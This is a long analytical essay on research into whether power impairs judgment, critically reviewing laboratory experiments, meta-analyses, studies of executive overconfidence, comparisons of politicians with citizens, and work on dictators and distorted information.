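Researchers who use the essays have an explanation for some of these failures. A person who struggles to recall a time when she had power may conclude that she doesn't usually have much, so the exercise could leave her feeling no more powerful than before. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues tested this in four online experiments in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017).

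In the first three experiments, people wrote about having or lacking power, answered a question about something else, and then rated how easily the memory had come to mind. Among people who found it easy, those who had written about having power felt more confident, were slower to obey a landlord who wanted them to move out, and were more tolerant of speeding. Among people who found it hard, these differences disappeared or tended to reverse.

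In the fourth experiment, Lammers and colleagues set the difficulty themselves by asking for either two memories or eight. With two memories, the high-power group rated their confidence at 5.26 out of 7 and the low-power group at 4.09. With eight, the ratings were 4.76 and 4.62. This is good evidence that difficulty matters, at least for how confident people say they feel.

Ease of recall is less convincing as an explanation for failed replications. In the first three experiments, most people found the memory easy to recall, with average ratings above 5 on a seven-point scale. Yet in two of the three, power had no reliable effect on people who gave an average rating. If the essay doesn't affect a typical participant, other teams could find no effect even if their participants had no unusual trouble recalling a memory.

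The speeding experiment also has the baseline problem. Judging by the regression figures, how easily the memory came made almost no difference to people who had written about having power. Nearly all of the pattern came from people who had written about lacking power, who disapproved of speeding much more when the memory came easily. So the experiment may have measured the effects of remembering powerlessness.

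Lammers and colleagues recommend that future researchers measure how easily participants recall the memories. For a fair test, researchers would also state in advance that the effect should appear only among people who find the task easy. Otherwise anyone can blame a failed replication on participants' difficulty recalling the memories.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also work out the purpose of the experiment and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In Cusack and colleagues' first online experiment, 14% of the people who finished already knew the essay task, mostly because people on recruitment websites take part in many studies. The researchers also asked everyone what they thought the hypothesis was. After they excluded the people who knew the task and some others, ten of the 76 people left in the power group had mentioned power or control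 affecting performance, compared with one of the 84 in the control group. They excluded these eleven people too, but many researchers don't ask participants to guess the hypothesis.

Lammers and colleagues reply that people who had to list eight memories of power should have been the most likely to guess the study's purpose, yet they showed the weakest effect. This suggests that guessing doesn't explain everything, but people who have just struggled through eight memories may be too tired or annoyed to give the answers they think the researchers want. Such answers are also easy to give when the only question is how confident you feel. Khademi and colleagues' experiment fits the guessing explanation better, because power affected what people said about taking risks more than what they did when money depended on it.

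### Real control over other people's money

Sturm and Antonakis want researchers to give people real power and real stakes. Antonakis and three others had already tried this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015).

In their first experiment, the researchers randomly picked 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland as leaders. Each leader decided how many points she and her anonymous followers would get, and the points were later exchanged for money. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. She could give up 10 so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 and leave the follower with 180 fewer. Taking extra always reduced the group's total.

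Some leaders had one follower and others had three. From their statistical model, Bendahan and colleagues estimated these chances that a leader would take extra:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said that a leader should take extra, and the researchers told everyone this result. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten they received the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47% of those whose power stayed low took nothing extra in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty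 didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was larger in leaders with more testosterone.

This is much better evidence than an essay can provide. The experiment assigned power at random, so selection can't explain the result, and the poll had, if anything, put pressure on leaders to behave well. It's less clear that power changed how the leaders thought. Bendahan and colleagues think that leaders weigh the extra money against the discomfort of breaking a norm, and that power reduces the discomfort. They assume the discomfort grows in proportion to how far the leader goes beyond the norm. But if breaking the norm by any amount felt as bad as losing 60 points, a leader would turn down an extra 50 points and accept an extra 150. She would then break the norm when given the fourth option, without any change in how she thinks.

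Having more followers also changes the choice itself. When a leader took an extra 50 points, the followers always lost 60 in total, so a single follower lost all 60, while three lost 20 each. A leader who cares how badly each person is hurt could find it easier to justify taking 20 from each of three people. Real leaders often face this sort of choice, since a finance minister can raise a large sum by taking a few pounds from everybody, but the effect comes from the options leaders have rather than from a change in how they think.

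Power may also change how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues (2019) found what they call suggestive evidence that power over other people makes leaders more self-interested partly by weakening their principled moral reasoning.

These leaders knew exactly what each option would do and had nobody to advise them, so they could be selfish but not wrong about the facts.

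### Combining hundreds of studies

One response to unreliable single experiments is to combine them. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such effort so far, combining 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Sabey and colleagues concluded that the theory is well supported. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less inhibited behaviour, and it was more strongly linked to these approach-related outcomes than to threat, caution and other signs of inhibition. They also concluded that power affects behaviour mainly through people's feelings, and less through attention and thinking.

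This updates Guinote's review, which found the evidence on emotion mixed. It also suggests that a powerful person who brushes off a warning may be in too good a mood to worry about it, even if she has understood it. But mood may not explain power's effect on every kind of judgment. When See and colleagues tested whether it explained why students who felt powerful took less advice, they found that it didn't.

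Pooling studies makes an estimate of a correlation more precise, but it doesn't show what causes the correlation. Suppose that cheerful people tend to feel powerful and also tend to act boldly, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. Feeling powerful and acting boldly will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if neither affects the other. Averaging 800 surveys would give a figure very close to 0.25 without explaining it. Boldness may also help people gain power. Experiments that randomly assign power avoid these problems when they measure its effects, but not when they measure how the resulting feelings affect behaviour, because the feelings aren't randomly assigned.

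The missing baseline also remains a problem. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Sabey works, says the result shows that feeling powerful pushes people towards action more than feeling powerless pushes them towards caution. To know that, researchers would need to compare both groups with people in between. A strong link between power and attention to rewards could arise because powerless people stop noticing rewards, while powerful people notice them as much as they always did.

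In the same article, Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it magnifies whatever is already in a person, good and bad. The studies do link power to both helping and aggression. But those links could also appear if power made everyone, whatever their character, a little more helpful in some situations and a little more aggressive in others.

Published studies may also be a biased sample. Suppose 200 teams test an effect that doesn't exist. About five will get a statistically significant result in the predicted direction by luck, and if journals publish only those five, a meta-analysis will show a solid effect. Something like this seems to have happened with ego depletion, the idea that using willpower wears it out. Frankenbach (2023), in a psychology dissertation on bias in such research, writes that hundreds of studies documented an effect that probably does not exist. The number of studies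 behind a theory is therefore weak evidence for it, unless many of them had to be published whatever their results.

### Holding power and feeling powerful

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, ran a smaller meta-analysis, of 154 papers, but separated the power people hold from the power they feel. After they corrected for measurement error, approach behaviour had a correlation of 0.09 with the power people held and 0.23 with the power they felt. Felt power accounted for 89% of the variation in approach behaviour that the two kinds of power explained.

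The correlations imply that position and the sense of power together explain only about 4% of the differences in people's approach behaviour, so the sense of power accounts for 89% of a small amount. The correlations also varied widely between studies, and Wei and Jiao estimate that in some settings more power goes with less approach behaviour.

Part of the gap could come from self-report. When a manager rates both her influence and how often she speaks up, a flattering view of herself will raise both answers, but it won't change her position on the organisation chart. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because studies by See and colleagues and by Sekścińska and colleagues recorded people's decisions instead of asking about them, and found links with the sense of power about as strong as Wei and Jiao's average.

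The two categories also differ in how the studies measured power. Wei and Jiao counted recall priming and role-play as subjective power, so that category includes many laboratory experiments, with the problems described above. For objective power, they included studies that judged a chief executive's power from things like tenure or board size. Crude measures like these produce weak correlations even when the real connection is strong. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing laboratory experiments on students with studies of company records.

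It's also hard to apply the result to judgment, because Wei and Jiao's list of approach behaviours is broad. It includes some that many psychologists expect power to increase (risk-taking, aggression and corruption) and others they expect it to reduce (asking for advice, taking advice and seeing other people's viewpoints). An average over all of them is weak evidence about whether power makes people worse decision-makers.

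To check for publication bias, Wei and Jiao included unpublished dissertations and calculated how many missing studies with no effect would make each result insignificant. For approach behaviour, it would take 8,620, far above the usual safety threshold of 975. But this calculation assumes that the missing studies average zero effect. If researchers tend to shelve results that go against the theory, the missing studies average less than zero, and far fewer would be enough. For the link between position and inhibition, it would take only 15, below the threshold of 35. That link rests on five samples and is the opposite of what the theory predicts, with people in higher positions showing slightly more inhibition.

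In the few studies that measured both, position and the sense of power had a correlation of 0.42, so many people in senior jobs don't feel especially powerful. If behaviour depends on the feeling, some executives may behave no differently from their staff, and some staff may be as overconfident as any executive. To find out, researchers would need to take people's positions from company records, ask them how powerful they feel, and observe their decisions rather than rely on self-reports.

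## Studies of executives

Companies keep records of their executives' decisions, so researchers can study the judgment of powerful people without asking students to imagine having power. Most of these studies compare executives with each other rather than with less powerful people, which makes them better evidence of what overconfident executives do than of whether power made them overconfident.

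### Forecasting the stock market

In 2001, Duke University began asking American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should therefore land between the two figures 80% of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts, from surveys up to March 2011, and found that the return landed in the range only 36.3% of the time.

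This is severe overprecision. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range covering the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would have been about 42 points wide.

Everyone who answers in the same quarter is predicting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to forty overlapping tests. In early 2008, none of 280 executives gave a range that included the coming crash. But bad luck can't explain the whole result, because even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006 the executives' ranges included the return only 59% of the time. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' projects.

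There is little sign that power caused this overprecision. Ben-David and colleagues note that participants in laboratory studies, mostly students, are about as overprecise. Executives at companies with sales above $500 million did slightly better than those at smaller companies (38.0% against 34.2%), although they probably had more power. Company size is a crude measure of power, and large companies may hire better forecasters, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if power made people overprecise.

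In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues followed the survey until 2017 to see whether executives learned from their mistakes. From late 2011 onwards, the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 24.0% of the time. The executives were too sure of their predictions but not too optimistic about the market, since the average return they predicted and the actual average were both 5.0%.

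Executives who missed widened their range a year later by only 2 percentage points, from an average of about 12, when they needed a range of about 40. They widened it by 3 points after their first miss, but by the ninth they had stopped widening it. The executives who were most overprecise at the start learned the least. Boutros and colleagues point out that a person who updated her beliefs logically but began with far too much confidence in them would behave this way.

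Executives whose ranges contained the return narrowed them by an average of 5.6 points the following year. Boutros, Graham and Harvey say in *Managerial Recalibrations*, an earlier version of the paper, that lucky forecasts fuel more overconfidence. Some of this narrowing may be regression to the mean. An unusually wide range is more likely to contain the return, and an executive who happens to give one will probably give a more typical range next time regardless. The same effect could account for some of the widening after a miss, in which case executives learned even less than they seemed to.

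Subordinates withholding bad news can't explain these results. A finance director's staff might hide a failing project from her, but she can see for herself what the stock market did last year.

### Holding stock options too long

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred overconfidence from how long chief executives kept their stock options. Companies often pay chief executives partly in these options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 100,000 shares at $10, and the price rises to $30. She can buy the shares, sell them at once and make $2 million. Her salary, reputation and other shares already depend on the company, so a cautious person would take the money and invest it elsewhere. If she keeps the options for years, she probably expects the price to keep rising. In Stanford GSB's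 *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, Malmendier says such people think that "under their glorious leadership the stock prices will keep going up".

Malmendier and Tate's main measure, "Longholder", classifies chief executives as overconfident if they ever kept a valuable stock option until its final year. By then, the share price was typically more than three and a half times the price the option let them buy at.

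Longholder measures overestimation of what the company will earn under its current chief executive, not overprecision. Overprecision could even have the opposite effect. An option is worth more when the share price might move a lot, so an executive who is too sure where the price is going has less reason to keep the option. A chief executive could therefore seem overconfident in the Duke survey but not by Longholder, or the reverse.

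Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, use a simple model to predict what overconfident chief executives will do:

return the chief executive expects = R(I) × (1 + Δ)

R(I) is what an investment of I dollars will bring in on average, and Δ is the fraction by which the chief executive overestimates it. If we ignore interest, a company should keep investing until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. If Δ is 0.25, the chief executive will keep investing until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents, because she thinks it brings back a dollar.

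An overconfident chief executive will be reluctant to invest when the company is short of cash and would have to sell new shares to pay for the investment, because she thinks the shares are worth more than investors will pay. Her investment should therefore rise and fall with the company's cash. In data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, Malmendier and Tate found that investment followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives than under others, especially in companies that depended on selling shares.

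Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions*, then studied mergers at 394 of these companies. Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of the years they were in charge, compared with 11% for other chief executives. The buyer's shares also fell more under Longholders, by 0.90% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% under other chief executives. Malmendier and Tate calculate that Longholders were about 11% of the chief executives but accounted for 44% of the value that buyers' shareholders lost around merger bids.

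Longholders probably weren't keeping their options because they knew something good about the company that investors didn't, since on average they would have done at least as well by cashing in earlier and buying the S&P 500. The extra acquisitions also came mainly from those who lost money by waiting, although the difference between them and those who gained could be chance (p = 0.14). Malmendier and Tate argue that a taste for risk wouldn't explain why Longholders preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash, or why they were especially likely to buy companies in unrelated industries. More than two thirds of Longholders had made other trades in their own portfolios during the two years before the option's final year, so they weren't just neglecting their finances.

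Malmendier and Tate also counted how often the business press called each chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than, for example, "cautious" or "frugal", and found similar results. Together, these checks make overconfidence a plausible explanation, but Longholders could still have another trait that often accompanies it, or could be responding sensibly to restrictions in their pay contracts.

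The option data don't show how common overconfidence is among chief executives. The 2004 paper classified 85 of 661 (13%) as overconfident by the Longholder measure, but 97 of 158 (61%) by a measure based on buying more of their own company's shares. The data also include no one with less power for comparison. The nearest thing to a test of power is a comparison between chief executives who were also president and chairman and those who weren't. Those with the extra titles tied investment more closely to cash flow, but having the titles usually didn't predict more mergers.

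### Paying too much for takeovers

A company that buys another usually has to pay a premium over the market price of the other company's shares. If those shares are worth $1 billion and the buyer pays $1.4 billion, the premium is 40%. In a 1997 paper, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions to test whether overconfident chief executives paid higher premiums.

They used the company's recent performance, recent press praise for the chief executive, a measure of the chief executive's self-importance, and a combination of the three. All four went with higher premiums. According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, the researchers measured praise by counting favourable articles in the business press. (The title comes from Warren Buffett, who compared managers who overpay for companies to princesses who are sure that their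 kiss will turn a toad into a prince.)

These are indirect measures of overconfidence. A company that has done well can afford to pay more, and the seller knows this, while the press may have praised some chief executives because they were good at their jobs. But shareholders in the buying companies lost money on average, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger and the premiums higher. If the chief executives' confidence had been justified, we would expect the opposite.

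The link between hubris and premiums was stronger when the board had many inside directors, who usually work for the company, and when the chief executive also chaired the board. A more independent board could prevent a bad deal even if it didn't make the chief executive less sure of it, so two equally overconfident people might do very different amounts of damage. But companies don't choose their boards at random, and a domineering chief executive may have helped to choose a weak one.

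### Flattery

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied whether praise from colleagues makes chief executives overconfident. In January 2001 they sent surveys to chief executives of American companies with more than $100 million in sales, and the analysis included 451 of them. They also surveyed 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these chief executives. Most were directors of companies on whose boards the chief executive sat, including his own, or managers at other companies, rather than his subordinates.

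Park and colleagues asked people who worked with chief executives how often in the past year they had exaggerated a compliment to the chief executive or expressed more agreement than they felt. On average, they had slightly exaggerated a compliment about his insight on strategy 3.6 times, and had agreed with his view on strategy without fully sharing it 3.3 times. Chief executives with high social status, such as those with several board seats and an elite education, received more flattery, especially from people of lower status.

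Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking the chief executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of their peers, then subtracting the ratings that the directors and managers gave them. This gap is close to overplacement if the directors and managers rated fairly. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to have a larger gap, with a correlation of 0.24.

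The same people reported the flattery and rated the chief executive, but this doesn't seem to have created the correlation. It could have, because a director who thinks little of a chief executive has to exaggerate to say anything nice about him, and her low rating also widens the gap. But flattery was almost unrelated to what the directors and managers thought of the chief executive's judgment (a correlation of −0.03).

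Overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy after poor results. Park and colleagues measured changes in strategy from company accounts, using figures such as spending on research and advertising, so the measure didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Companies that changed strategy less did worse than their competitors over the following years, and poor performance made the board more likely to dismiss the chief executive. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that heavily flattered chief executives of struggling companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

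The study didn't assign flattery at random, so other differences between the chief executives could explain part of this. Still, it suggests that power could make people overconfident by changing how others behave towards them. A chief executive may not realise how many of the colleagues who praise her strategy want her to recommend them for a board seat. Seeking advice from people who aren't friends may help, since chief executives in the same data who did so made larger changes in strategy.

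Falling for flattery may also damage a leader's reputation. *Too Naïve to Lead* reports experiments and other studies, with 4,612 participants in total, in which people often saw leaders who did favours for flatterers as naive.

### When overconfidence helps

Many people turn down risky projects that would be worth trying, so a company may gain from a boss who overestimates her chances. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh tested this in 2012, using stock options and press coverage to identify overconfident chief executives. Their companies spent more on innovation and got more patents and patent citations for the same research spending. But they did so only in innovative industries, and their share prices were more volatile.

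Malmendier and Tate accept that overconfidence may be useful in some ways, such as encouraging entrepreneurship, but they argue that it isn't useful in mergers. Both can be true, because a software company that tries ten unlikely products can drop the nine that fail, whereas a company that overpays for a large competitor can't easily get its money back. An overconfident chief executive may therefore do more good where mistakes are small and reversible.

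Some evidence suggests that some boards choose overconfident chief executives on purpose. Mature, low-risk companies that might benefit from a new strategy tend to appoint overconfident executives, and these companies then rise in value and innovate more efficiently. Riskier, less mature companies show no clear gain in value from promoting such people.

### Selection or change

Companies could also select overconfident people without meaning to. Ben-David and colleagues describe an argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks, so they tend either to reach the top or to get fired, while other managers end up in the middle.

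Suppose ten managers compete to become chief executive. Nine run safe projects that each make $5 million. The tenth is overconfident and runs a project that is equally likely to make $15 million or lose $5 million, which also averages $5 million. If the board promotes whoever made the most money, she gets the job half the time. Across many such companies, overconfident people would be a tenth of the managers but half of the chief executives, even though they were no better at their jobs.

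Some of the evidence fits the idea that overconfident people are more likely to become executives. The Duke executives' overprecision was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.53 between one-year forecasts that the same person made at least a year apart. Wayne Huizenga, the head of the video rental company Blockbuster, made four acquisitions between 1987 and 1989, before he first held options too long in Malmendier and Tate's data, and three more in the next five years. But a trait that is stable in executives may still have developed as they rose to that position.

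Ben-David and colleagues also studied companies that changed chief financial officers. Investment rose more over the next two years when the new officer's ten-year forecasts were more overprecise, but overprecision in their one-year forecasts showed no such link. This suggests that overconfident people bring their habits with them, though a company already planning to expand might have looked for someone bold.

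The flattery study is better evidence that people change. Park and colleagues had also measured overconfidence a year earlier for 313 of the chief executives. The results were much the same after they accounted for that earlier overconfidence, so flattery doesn't seem to go only to people who were already overconfident. But everyone in the study was a chief executive throughout, so it can't show how promotion affected them.

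None of these studies measured the same people's confidence before and after promotion. A large company could do this by asking all its middle managers for forecasts like those in the Duke survey every year, including after some are promoted. Suppose that, before any promotions, the ranges given by managers who were later promoted contained the actual market return 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the other managers, and neither figure changed afterwards. That would point to selection, with more overconfident managers being more likely to win promotion. If both groups started at 60% and only the promoted managers fell to 40%, promotion probably made them more overconfident. The company could also ask for forecasts about the managers' own departments. If the promoted managers got worse at these but not at predicting the market, their subordinates might have stopped telling them about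 problems.

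## Studies of elected politicians and autocrats

Political scientists have compared people who hold power with people who don't, which most researchers who study executives have not done. They have given serving politicians and ordinary citizens the same decisions to make, and one team tested candidates who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election.

### The same questions for politicians and citizens

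*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel reason better than the people who elect them. The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews, and representative samples of citizens answered the same questions online.

In 2014, 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens answered a version of the "Asian disease" problem. In its usual wording, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each option, and others read how many would die. The options are the same either way, so the wording shouldn't affect anyone's choice.

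The tasks in 2015 were about public money. In the largest, 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens voted on whether to give another $100 million to a $500 million small-business loan programme that had fallen $50 million or $200 million short of recovering its costs. Participants also chose between two economic plans, one of which the researchers presented as the status quo. Finally, they could build a community centre in six months with $10 million or wait two years for a larger sum, and the researchers recorded the smallest sum for which participants would wait.

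These are the results in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the wording was about gains | 41% (32–52) | 36% (33–39) |
| Chose the gamble when the wording was about losses | 80% (69–88) | 71% (67–74) |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% (80–87) | 71% (70–72) |
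| Kept the existing economic plan | 67% (63–72) | 64% (63–66) |
| Sum needed to wait two years | $14.3m (13.9–14.7) | $14.6m (14.4–14.8) |

Politicians and citizens differed clearly only in the vote on the loan programme. Sheffer and colleagues also conclude that politicians stick more to the status quo, but the overall gap is three percentage points and comes mostly from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens kept the existing plan. In Belgium, where most of the politicians came from, they were no more attached to the existing plan than citizens were. The wording of the disease problem strongly affected both groups, by similar amounts.

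In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), Sheffer and Loewen attribute the result on loans to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it. They suggest that this could help explain why governments escalate wars in which they have already lost many soldiers. But it isn't clear that voting for the extension was a mistake. In the scenario, officials projected that the government would recover both the extra $100 million and the whole shortfall, a total of $150 million when the shortfall was $50 million and $300 million when it was $200 million. Anyone who believed this forecast had a good reason to vote yes.

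Every version of the question included a past loss, so the experiment can't show how many people would have backed an equally promising programme that had never lost money. People who commit the sunk-cost fallacy should be more willing to extend a programme after a larger loss, but 81% of politicians voted for the extension after the large loss and 86% after the small one. Perhaps politicians trust officials' forecasts more than citizens do. If so, they were more open to advice than citizens, whereas See and colleagues found that making students feel powerful made them less open to it.

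The politicians' views on economic policy don't explain the gap. Support for the extension was 87% among politicians who favoured government intervention in the economy and 81% among those who opposed it, both well above the citizens' 71%.

The study gives little support to the idea that power makes people reckless. In the disease problem, politicians chose the gamble 3 to 6 points more often than citizens, depending on the country, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Not all of the politicians had much power, either. Only 22% of the members of Canada's House of Commons who took part in 2015 came from the governing Conservatives, who held 54% of the seats. The study does show that experience of government, and whatever voters look for in a candidate, didn't protect politicians from ordinary errors.

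### Confidence about re-election

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, studied members of national parliaments and separated accurate confidence about re-election from overconfidence. If two members both put their chances at 80%, but one really has an 80% chance and the other has a 40% chance, only the second is overconfident. Sheffer and Loewen argue that overconfident politicians are more willing to make risky decisions.

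The overconfident politician in this example also has the weaker seat, which might be enough to make her take risks. *Gambling for Re-election* used leaked information on how individual German members of parliament voted in 2021, in what amounted to a leadership election for the country's centre-right parties. When a member's chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower, the member was 2.9 points more likely to back the riskier candidate. Backing that candidate can be sensible for a member who would probably lose her seat under a steadier leader.

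To separate overconfidence from insecurity, researchers have to compare politicians whose seats are equally safe. Sheffer and Loewen measured seat safety separately, and their online appendix includes a check based on how politicians performed at the next election.

*Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites* (2025) found that Swedish local politicians were substantially overoptimistic about their parties' chances of winning office. It argues that we should expect leaders to be more prone to this than other politicians, even though they tend to have higher cognitive ability. Leading a party might make people more optimistic, but optimists could also be more likely to become leaders, since people who expect their party to lose have less reason to lead it.

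### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Comparing all election winners with all losers wouldn't rule out selection, but luck plays a large part in very close elections. If 2,000 people vote and the winner is ahead by six, rain in one village could have changed the result. Candidates who barely won should be much like candidates who barely lost, apart from having got the job. If the two groups behave differently later, holding office is probably the reason. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design.

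For *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), Enemark and colleagues recruited politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election. They had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to treat others as they have treated you. In a common game of this kind, one player gives some of her money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. A recipient who sends back a larger share to a generous partner than to a mean one is reciprocating. Enemark and colleagues found that holding office made politicians reciprocate more.

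This is better evidence that power changes people than any comparison of politicians with citizens, because selection can't easily explain it. But most theories of power would lead us to expect a different change. If power made people see others as tools, or lose interest in them, the office-holders should have cared less about how their partners had treated them. One possible explanation is that winning office doesn't always make people more independent, since a new councillor may need her party, colleagues and voters more than she did before.

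Enemark and colleagues point out that politicians rely on reciprocity both when they trade votes in a legislature and when they exchange public resources for private wealth. A councillor who remembers favours might persuade his colleagues to pay for a well by supporting their projects in return, or he might give the contract for the well to a builder who paid for his campaign posters. Holding office could make him both a better negotiator and easier to bribe, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that power corrupts.

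The study also has a version of the missing-baseline problem, because losing an election by a few votes might make a person bitter and less willing to return favours. Some of the difference would then come from losing rather than from holding office. Office also brings a salary, contacts and practice at bargaining, any of which could matter more than power.

The games didn't test judgment, but researchers could use the same design to do so. They could ask narrow winners and narrow losers for forecasts like those in the Duke survey and see whether the winners were more confident, or give both groups advice about the value of coins in a jar and see whether the winners listened to it less.

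*Politicians, institutional incentives, and citizen welfare* reports a giving game in rural India in which both politicians and non-politicians were selfish when anonymous and more generous when the interaction was personal. Making a promise beforehand affected politicians more than non-politicians, and being visible to others affected them less. The study didn't use a close-election design, so it can't show whether holding office made politicians care more about promises or whether people who care about promises go into politics.

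### Rulers whom nobody can remove

Elected politicians have to face voters, and most dictators have to face somebody too. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader to account for foreign policy, whereas personalist regimes have no group that can do this. In her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she divides dictatorships into four types, shown here with the cases she studies in detail:

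| | Insiders can remove the leader | Nobody can easily remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian leader | Machine (North Vietnam, the Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Boss (Stalin, Saddam Hussein) |
| Military leader | Junta (Argentina in the early 1980s, interwar Japan) | Strongman |

Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, summarise and criticise her findings. Bosses and Strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies and Machines to start militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They were significantly more likely to lose, but far more likely than constrained leaders to stay in power after a defeat. Machines started disputes about as often as democracies and were just as likely to win. Juntas started more disputes than democracies or Machines, but weren't significantly more likely to win or lose wars.

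It may look as if unchecked power ruined these rulers' judgment, since those with the fewest constraints started more fights and lost more of them. But we would see the same pattern if every ruler judged his chances perfectly. Suppose a ruler gains G if he wins a war and loses L if he is defeated. Attacking is worthwhile for him if his chance of winning, p, is high enough:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose victory is worth 10 to any ruler. If a Machine leader's colleagues would remove him after a defeat, he might lose 10 by being defeated, so he attacks only when his chance of winning is above 50%. A Boss who would stay in power either way might lose only 2, so he attacks whenever his chance is above 17%. He starts every war that the Machine leader would start, as well as many that he will probably lose. He fights more often and wins a smaller share of his wars, without having misjudged anything.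 Unconstrained rulers often survive defeat, which supports this explanation because it suggests that they have less to lose.

Selection could also contribute. A man who took power by killing his rivals was probably comfortable with violence before he had an army. Soldiers may also be more likely to take over in countries with hostile neighbours, and those countries might fight more under any government. One of the reviewers, Alex Weisiger, suggests that something outside Weeks's theory, such as Communist ideology, might explain the results.

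Another reviewer, Alexander Downes, points out that being answerable to someone doesn't always make a leader cautious. Weeks's four types leave out civilian governments that answer to a powerful army, a category he thinks fits Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Generals may threaten to remove a leader for being too peaceful, or start a conflict themselves without clear approval.

Weeks's comparison is therefore good evidence that constraints matter, but weak evidence that power changes how a ruler thinks. To test that, researchers would need to follow individual rulers as they escaped their constraints. Stalin, for example, shared power with other senior Bolsheviks in the 1920s and had most of them killed by 1940. If his predictions about other countries got worse over those years, power might have changed how he thought, but he might also have had worse information, because the survivors would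 have been much more careful about what they told him.

### How bad news fails to reach a ruler

Chief executives hear a lot of flattery, but unlike many dictators, they can't have people killed. That power may lead even a ruler whose mind works perfectly well to make a terrible decision.

Suppose a ruler wants to invade a neighbour and asks how many of his tanks work. The true answer is half. The colonel who knows this also knows that the ruler had an officer shot for defeatism last year. He may be punished tomorrow for telling the truth, whereas an exaggeration may hurt the army in six months, when he can probably blame somebody else. So he reports 60%. The brigadier above him has the same worry and makes it 70%, the general makes it 80%, and the defence minister tells the ruler 90%. Each of them has added only ten points, and the minister may sincerely believe the true figure is 80%.

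In a freer country, a newspaper or an opposition politician might find out about the broken tanks, but this ruler has closed the newspapers and locked up the opposition. He also fears his own officers, with good reason. Radtke's *War is Bad Advice* cites research in which coups from inside the regime accounted for nearly two thirds of dictators' removals. Downes lists measures that rulers take to prevent coups, such as replacing competent officers with loyal but incompetent ones, forbidding neighbouring units to communicate, and allowing little realistic training. These measures weaken the army and make its weakness harder to discover. If the tanks never leave the depot for an exercise, even an honest general may not know how many would break down on the way to the border.

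The ruler now has to decide how much to trust what he hears. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the army is ready. His officers always say it is ready when it is, and when it isn't, each of them admits this with probability h. After one officer has told him that the army is ready, he should believe it with this probability:

chance that the army is ready = 1 / (2 − h)

He should be 91% sure if his officers are fairly honest and h is 0.9, but only 53% sure if they are terrified and h is 0.1, because he would then almost certainly have heard the same thing either way. A ruler who thinks his terrified officers are honest will therefore be far too confident, even though he reasons correctly from that belief.

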